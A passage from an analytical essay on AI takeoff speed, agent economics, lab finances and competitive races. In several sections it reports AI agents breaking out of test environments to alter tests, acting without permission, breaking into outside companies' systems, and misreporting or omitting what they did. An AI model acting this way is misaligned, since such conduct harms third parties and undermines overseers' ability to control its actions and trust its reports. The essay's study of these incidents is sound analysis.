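| At least 100 years and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 of 38 | 14 |

Ten events account for the 14 clear cases in the bottom row. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share of about a third is closer to an upper limit for technology in general than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted 50 technologies and put 12 in its "big" category. Its author supposed that a third of those would meet the strictest test AI Impacts used, which would make the share 8 percent. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI.

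Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. One trend was the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, helping to start the current wave of AI research. Only two earlier years of contest results were available for comparison with AlexNet. Progress in both fields was already so fast that ten years' worth would have been an enormous leap.

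The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. The same warships also fit a curve that accelerates towards infinity, like Kremer's curve for population, and by that measure the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

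*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady improvement can cause a sudden jump. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. The first aeroplane to manage it was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to make the crossing in 1903, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships.

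Nuclear weapons are the example closest to what Yudkowsky fears. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at once. The bomb drew on newly discovered physics and needed a minimum quantity of material to work. It also followed a huge increase in spending, because by the time governments learned that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a very large effort. In Christiano's terms, nobody had been able to sell a slightly worse version first.

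### What a smooth index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a more recent record of AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. All four are OpenAI models, and other models set smaller records in between. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

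AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity was a jump equal to ten years of progress, and this record can't contain one. Even at the slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, ten years of progress would have been 80 points, and the whole rise since GPT-4 was 41. That supports Christiano's view of the path of general ability so far. But a model that arrived two years ahead of the trend could give one company a commanding lead without counting as a discontinuity under this standard.

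A smooth index is much weaker evidence about effects in the world. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job about 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it about 82 percent of the time. A customer might find the earlier system useless and the later one good enough to replace a whole team, even though accuracy improved gradually. The index also covers only abilities that someone has built a benchmark for, and companies choose when to release their models. Progress inside a company could therefore be more uneven than the public record.

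The record is evidence against the argument that AI's general test performance normally rises suddenly. It can't show whether a particular ability will have a threshold like the range of an aeroplane. To find that out, people would have to identify the threshold and track the trend towards it, which Grace thinks they could have done for intercontinental missiles.

### When AI research becomes the target

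Frontier labs now optimize directly for AI research ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This supports Christiano's side of the analogy in one respect, because the ability that could matter most for takeoff is no longer a by-product. Companies will probably build mediocre AI researchers, and put them to work, before they build excellent ones.

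It also gives Yudkowsky's side an argument. In Christiano's account, human abilities rose quickly because evolution began to optimize for something it had barely optimized for before. If earlier AI models were good at conversation and coding but had little training for research, training new models for research could produce a similarly quick rise. A lab can also profit from an AI that does research without selling it, by using it to build the next model. Outsiders might then see the improved products without seeing the weaker versions of the system that helped to make them.

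Christiano expected AI to overtake people as the main source of AI progress at about the point where it works as fast as they do. The speed of research would then take something like a year to double, then perhaps six months, then three. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of research. One measure Christiano offered was the fall in the computing power needed for a given task, which is essentially the algorithmic efficiency in the Jones equation.

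Yudkowsky compared the feedback to a nuclear pile, where each round of fission releases the neutrons for the next. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next round, but keeps growing if they lead to 1,001. A tiny change in design can therefore have a very large effect on the eventual outcome, but how soon that happens depends on the length of a round. At 0.1 percent growth per round, doubling takes about 700 rounds. A nuclear pile can complete them in minutes, while an AI company that needed three months for each round would take more than 170 years. Crossing the threshold would cause a sudden takeoff only if the gain per round were much larger or the rounds much shorter.

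## Why firms profit from more capable and more autonomous agents

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff by assuming that firms build whatever is most useful to customers at each stage. In AI, much of the extra usefulness comes from autonomy, the amount of work a system can do before a person has to step in.

Suppose a company pays an engineer $60 an hour for jobs that take ten hours each. An AI tool that suggests code and shortens each job to seven hours saves the company $180 per job, which is the most its seller can charge. An AI agent that does the job alone and leaves the engineer one hour of checking saves $540. Because agents can also run in parallel, an engineer who checks their work can finish ten jobs in ten hours, while an engineer with the tool finishes fewer than two.

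The gain from further automation grows as people's share of the work shrinks. If people do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/h, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Reducing h from 100 percent to 90 percent raises output by 11 percent, while reducing it from 10 percent to 5 percent doubles output. A firm that has already automated most of a job therefore gains the most from removing the last few human steps, if it can use the extra output.

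### From tools to agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculation separate from action in most software, so people could have very capable AI that never acted on its own.

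The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools that only advise people would lose to agents in the market. Customers mostly want an outcome, and advice still leaves them to do the work. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, and a rival that doesn't wait for human approval will trade first.

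A person working with an AI may eventually stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the players at first contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. But by about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also claims that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a system might have to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, to the nearest thousandth, by testing whether particular numbers lie above it. It would need on the order of 1,000 tests if it picked numbers at random, but only ten if each number halved the remaining range. Real problems rarely allow such a large reduction, but AlphaGo showed a similar pattern. It reached professional strength by learning to predict moves from records of human games, and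 became superhuman only when it played against itself and learned from the results.

Large language models make this part of the argument look weaker, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, and their developers added agency afterwards by training them to complete tasks. But this makes the commercial argument stronger, because a company with a good general model can turn it into an agent without starting again. Gwern accepts that laws or the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

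The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people and the physical world. He expects strong incentives to build them, because many valuable tasks require these abilities and planning systems may be the easiest to develop. The abilities might also emerge on their own as AI becomes more sophisticated. Some earlier arguments about dangerous AI assumed that such a system maximises a single mathematical measure of value, which Carlsmith tries not to assume.

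Firms' incentive to build agents that can plan is easier to see than their incentive to build agents that understand power. Booking flights requires an agent to plan, but takes very little understanding of power. An agent that runs a business has to predict how rivals, regulators and owners will react to its actions. It would be hard to sell an agent that did this well but had no understanding of what control over money or computers makes possible.

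### Services with limits

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether progress has to lead to agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. The LessWrong page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An example would be translating a book by Friday for a fixed price. Drexler thought such services could gradually automate human tasks, perhaps all of them. He saw agents as one product among many and, in a passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, denied that they were a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

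The later post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. According to the post, his report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. In practice, a translation service and an autonomous assistant can run on the same model, so limiting the translation service doesn't limit what the underlying model could do.

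Today's coding agents fit both Drexler's definition and Gwern's prediction. A customer can set a task, a budget and a deadline, and the agent plans and acts within those limits. But customers benefit from wider limits. Someone who trusts an agent with a day's work won't want to approve its steps every hour, so competition tends to push firms to offer agents that handle larger bounded tasks.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace accepts for the sake of argument that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, but objects that "goal-directed" is a vague term. The kind that customers pay for may not be the kind that leads a system to seize control of the world. For example, customers would like a flight-booking agent to try a second website when the first is down, but they have no reason to pay for one that breaks into the airline's computers to make the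 booking slightly more certain.

Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) argues that earlier work already addresses her objections, or that a slightly different version of the case for catastrophe avoids them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on a companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies more directly. It accepts that companies build agents because users want them, but claims that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix faulty tests.

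Grace seems right about what customers want. But if developers reward a model only for finishing the task, training will strengthen both useful and unwanted persistence. Commercial pressure can correct this only when someone notices the bad behaviour and loses money because of it.

### When an agent is worth deploying

Consider an agent that handles a task worth $100. It succeeds 90 percent of the time and uses $10 of compute per attempt. A failure earns nothing and does $500 of damage to the customer, perhaps by deleting records that someone then has to rebuild. The expected gain is:

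0.9 × $100 − $10 − 0.1 × $500 = $30

The price determines how the customer and the seller split this $30. If each failure also does $600 of damage to third parties, such as people whose private data the agent exposes, that adds an expected cost of $60. The customer and the seller still go ahead because they gain $30 between them, even though society as a whole loses $30 per task.

Firms already have some profit incentive to make agents reliable, because customers bear losses when an agent fails. If p is the probability of failure and D is the damage to the customer in dollars, the agent is worth using when p is below 90/(100 + D). If failures do no damage, the agent is worth using at any failure rate below 90 percent. That limit falls to 15 percent when D is $500 and to about 1.8 percent when D is $5,000.

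Firms should therefore start by giving agents tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as writing drafts or writing code that automatic tests will check. As agents become more reliable, firms can give them riskier work. Even if adoption is sudden within each kind of job, it could be gradual across the economy, because agents will become reliable enough for different jobs at different times.

### What liability and reputation change

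If the law makes the customer or the seller pay for damage to third parties, they lose $30 per task on the agent in the example. They will then wait to deploy it until it fails less than 7.5 percent of the time, half the failure rate they would otherwise accept. Liability also makes reliability more profitable, because each percentage point cut from the failure rate is worth $12 instead of $6.

Liability can also make an agent with human review more profitable than a fully autonomous one, and so change which product firms want. Suppose a reviewer costs $45 per task and catches 80 percent of failures before they do any damage. Without liability, the reviewer saves the customer an expected $40, so the customer is better off without one. With liability, the reviewer saves an expected $88, and the task yields $13 instead of losing $30.

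Reputation matters when customers don't know how often an agent fails. A customer who wrongly believes the failure rate is 5 percent expects a gain of $60 instead of $30 and may pay too much. Bad experiences correct the mistake over time, and a seller that wants repeat business has a reason to avoid them. But reputation is a poor safeguard against damage to strangers, especially if nobody can trace the damage to the agent.

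Neither protection is adequate for the largest harms. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $100,000.

Anthropic warned investors about such harms when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages concern risks. These include the possibility that AI could threaten humanity, which could also expose the company to product liability and reputational harm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This gives the directors a reason to forgo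 some profit, but unlike liability, it doesn't make the company pay for each failure.

### What customers have paid for

Agents have become a large business for Anthropic, although their exact share of its revenue is uncertain. According to the investment site inter.capital, annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total was then about $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18 percent. The share for all coding and agent products was probably higher, because other companies also build such products on Claude.

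Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text its models process, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) adds that the company expects usage charges to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. A long agent run therefore earns much more than a short answer. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users who don't write code pay less than $75 a month on average. One person can ask only so many questions in a month, but an engineer can keep several agents working all day.

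Competition limits how much a seller can gain from longer runs. Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so customers must run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. So far their usage has grown by much more. In September 2026, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

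That pace may not last. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes companies watching their AI spending more closely and setting limits for their engineers. Daily use of OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation.

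Spending also shows only that customers expected a benefit. An agent can speed up one part of a job by much more than it raises the output of the whole job. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed to release software. By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of coding then raises the number of releases by only about 29 percent, because testing, design and decisions about what to build take as long as before. More releases may not increase sales either, because faster production doesn't give people more time to use software.

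AI companies may get more from agents than their customers do. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that since April 2026, Anthropic's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock. List prices normally overstate what it costs a company to use its own product, but Anthropic is short of computing power, so its internal use may displace paying customers. If so, list prices are a reasonable guide to the income it gives up. The company evidently expects a large return, partly because it uses each version of Claude to help build the next.

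### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks without human help and planned to release it in October 2026. In late September the company dropped the release after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

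The model had also become more persistent on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between increasing this persistence and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. This is some evidence against an optimistic reading of Grace's argument, because customers want a model that persists without taking such actions, and OpenAI had trouble supplying one.

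Customers would also have trouble measuring the overreach. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra, the version it had already released, better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint. A customer estimating p in the deployment example could get very different figures from these two sets of tests.

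After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had been willing to give up some sales over poor reliability, but it still released a model that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in this respect.

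OpenAI also faced pressure from outside its customer base. Test versions of AI models had recently gained access to other organisations' online platforms, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for a time. The decision shows unreliable behaviour can stop a release, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have made the same choice under pressure from customers alone.

### Which abilities profit rewards

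Firms have the strongest profit incentive to develop abilities whose results a buyer can check, such as writing code that passes its tests or completing a long task at low cost. They also have an incentive to make agents show restraint when overstepping would hurt the customer. The incentive is weaker for honesty about work the customer can't inspect, and weaker still for avoiding harm to strangers. An AI that was very good at making other companies' systems safer could benefit everyone, but its developer might collect only a small part of that benefit.

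A frontier lab can use an AI's research ability itself, without an outside buyer, and it quickly learns whether the resulting experiments and models are any good. The lab therefore has a strong incentive to improve that ability.

Christiano's argument for smooth progress applies best to abilities that firms already find profitable. Other abilities may lag for years, then improve quickly if a new law or a serious accident makes them valuable. Christiano thinks human abilities followed a similar pattern, improving quickly once evolution began to select for them.

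## Scale, competition and the money behind frontier AI

Like the disk-drive design in Romer's example, an AI model has a one-time cost that its developer can spread over any number of customers. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on development and 10 cents on compute for each task. The average cost per task is $1.10 if customers run 1 billion tasks, 20 cents at 10 billion, and 11 cents at 100 billion. If the company charges 25 cents per task, 15 cents goes towards the development cost, which it recovers after about 6.7 billion tasks.

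Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It kept about 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents. A chip shortage may have raised these margins, because Anthropic had more demand than it could serve and so didn't have to run spare capacity.

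Falling average costs usually favour the largest firm, which can undercut its competitors. In AI this advantage is temporary, because other firms soon match the leading model.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Suppose customers in the example run 2 billion tasks a month, so the company earns $300 million a month towards recovering the $1 billion it spent. If a rival offers an equally good model at cost after three months, the company has recovered only $900 million and loses $100 million on the model. If the rival takes six months, the company makes a profit of $800 million.

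Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, realistically lag the best closed models by about three months. Epoch AI compared the two in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). The gap varies by model and by test, and it hadn't closed in September 2026, when the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for its best open-weight model, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

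Leads among the closed models can be even shorter. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in the first days of September, shared first place on the same index until Opus 5.5 passed them later that month. Anthropic also replaces its own models quickly. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the more capable Mythos two months after that.

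Rivals can catch up partly by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) describes the problem this creates for Anthropic, which earns revenue from usage that may also help its competitors.

As a result, the price of a fixed level of ability falls very fast. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of matching an earlier model's performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. At the median rate, work that cost $1 would cost 2 cents a year later. Prices for the newest models fall more slowly, because customers pay extra for abilities they can't get elsewhere. For example, typical work costs about 25 percent less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5.

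Even a free model needs chips to run, so competition can't push prices below the cost of compute. That cost had been falling by around 30 percent a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30 percent over four months in early 2026. A lab with plenty of chips can therefore keep earning money from an ageing model while its rivals are short of chips, but it needs a better model to earn more than that.

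### Where the money goes

Most of a lab's computing power goes into building the next model. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not publish the exact split.

AI companies may use only a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, trial versions and models OpenAI never released.

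Following is cheaper than leading because a follower can skip many of the leader's experiments. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on research compute, of which $500 million pays for the final training run. A competitor that learns which methods worked could in principle build the same model for a tenth of the price. In practice it would need some experiments of its own, because papers and finished models reveal only part of how the model was built. But any saving lets rivals catch up sooner and gives the leader less time to recover its costs.

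Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue while losing far less money. Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from its amended stock-market filing, covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's come from press reports about what it told its investors, including PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
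|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47 percent | about 50 percent |
| Operating loss, including stock-based pay | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Its estimates deserve some caution, because in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

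Cloud companies pay for much of the equipment. After the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than the year before. Some of that is for their own products. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft all sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

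### Spending on revenue that hasn't arrived

Labs have to order computing capacity long before they know how much they will need. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $10 billion, spends half of it on compute and expects revenue to quadruple every year. It expects annual revenue of $80 billion in 18 months, so it orders $40 billion a year of capacity for then. If revenue only doubles every year, the lab will owe $40 billion a year for compute while bringing in only $28 billion.

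Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, compared with annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, according to the amended filing. Some are flexible, such as a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

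Ordering too little compute is also expensive, because suppliers charge considerably more for capacity bought at short notice. Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra capacity this way in the third quarter of 2026, which was a main reason it returned to an operating loss. Its revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but then fell to about $1.70.

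Investors cover the gap between a lab's current revenue and its future costs, so its research budget depends heavily on what they expect. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its November IPO, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). It raised about $81 billion by selling just over 5 percent of the company, more than a year's revenue at the latest pace. Before the IPO, it had already raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

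Expectations can also change much faster than revenue. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), but about $1.4 trillion two weeks later. OpenAI has struggled to close a funding round it had already cut to $20 billion. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

Some of the money also comes from companies that profit when labs spend it. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). All of them make, design or rent out computing hardware, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic's profits than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

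Takeoff speed depends partly on research spending, which can grow faster than revenue while investors are optimistic and could fall even while AI keeps improving. Formal models of how revenue funds research often assume that a lab reinvests a steady share of its income. OpenAI's share has been well above 100 percent, with costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

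### What competition does to research

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes firms invest more in research. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a better model would earn its owner $15 billion. The lab would gain only $5 billion a year from developing the better model, because it would lose the $10 billion from the old one. A newcomer would gain the full $15 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect.

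The comparison changes if the newcomer is likely to succeed. Suppose competition would then lower prices for both, leaving the established lab with $2 billion from its old model and the newcomer with $11 billion. Developing the new model first is now worth $13 billion to the established lab ($15 billion minus $2 billion), which is more than the $11 billion the newcomer could gain. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Their argument fits frontier labs better than Arrow's secure monopolist does, because these labs replace profitable models within months.

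Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile the two effects of competition in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, competition mainly reduces the profits of firms that are level with each other. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion and a laggard earns nothing, while two level firms earn $4 billion each under mild competition and $1 billion each under fierce competition. Fierce competition then raises the reward for pulling ahead from $6 billion to $9 billion, but cuts the reward for catching up from $4 billion to $1 billion.

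Competition therefore speeds up research where firms are close in technology and slows it where one is well ahead. Across a whole economy, research in the model first rises with competition, then falls once too many industries consist of a leader and discouraged followers. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in the patents of British companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough for the first effect to apply, and OpenAI's spending surged in the year Anthropic overtook it in sales. This is only weak evidence for the model, since cheap capital and rising demand would also have increased spending. The second effect is harder to see, because weaker labs have kept investing even though prices for second-best models collapse. They may be doing so because distillation lets them catch up cheaply, or because investors are betting on a later breakthrough.

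### A race in which safety costs speed

In these models a firm chooses only how much to invest. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added a choice about safety in *Racing to the precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

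If there's no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much it minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by going just below 0.3. Winning this way gives the follower an expected payoff of about 0.3, while letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it cuts safety and wins. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than losing. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead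 divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the top team's average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

Information can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to win, so it has more reason to take the risk than a team that can't tell where it stands. Armstrong and his coauthors found that the danger was lowest when teams didn't even know their own capability.

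The model assumes a single race with one prize, whereas labs release new AI models every few months and can earn money without finishing first. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers pay for some kinds of reliability. Its result about leads nonetheless resembles Anthropic's policy change in February 2026, which dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

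### When a lab gains from slowing alone

Suppose two labs each expect $50 billion in profit if neither gets ahead. If one races while the other slows down, the racing lab takes $30 billion of the slower lab's profit. But each lab that races also costs both labs $20 billion apiece in expected damage from accidents, tighter laws and lost public trust.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
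|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | $50 billion | $0 |
| This lab races | $60 billion | $10 billion |

Each lab earns $10 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore race and earn $10 billion each, though they could have earned $50 billion each if both had slowed down.

If racing instead did $35 billion of damage to the lab that raced, the lab would be better off slowing down even if its rivals didn't, because the damage avoided would exceed the $30 billion of profit given up. As with the decision to deploy an agent, the choice depends on how much of the damage the company itself has to bear.

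The pauses in the summer of 2026 fit this case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after disclosing more unauthorised behaviour by its agents. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company suspended some tests and its riskier training for several weeks.

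Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same. An AI that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and worries its customers. A short pause sets a developer back relatively little, since two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead. OpenAI's revenue still rose by about 50% that quarter.

A pause in training can raise revenue at first. Anthropic uses most of its computing power for research and has had more demand than it can serve, so it could move chips from training to serving paying customers, at least where the hardware suits both uses. A long pause hurts the company later, when rivals release better models and it still has to pay for compute. Six months of Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost about $50 billion on average.

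### Slowing together

In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz also reads the company's share prospectus as committing it only to the evaluators, with the rest depending on the whole industry taking part.

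Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, noting that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. These replies fit the payoffs in the table. Agreeing in public and letting evaluators in require little sacrifice, but nobody offered to slow down first and wait for the others.

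Amodei went further on the day Anthropic listed its shares, promising that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is compatible with the prospectus if he meant delaying a particular unsafe model, which Anthropic has reason to do even if its rivals do not. It would be a much larger promise if he meant the general pace of research. Mowshowitz also found a claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

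Anthropic's founders have some protection from shareholders who want faster growth. Their special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to the company's prospectus, and a trust with no financial stake will eventually elect a majority of the board. But neither arrangement reduces what the company owes its suppliers, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise more money.

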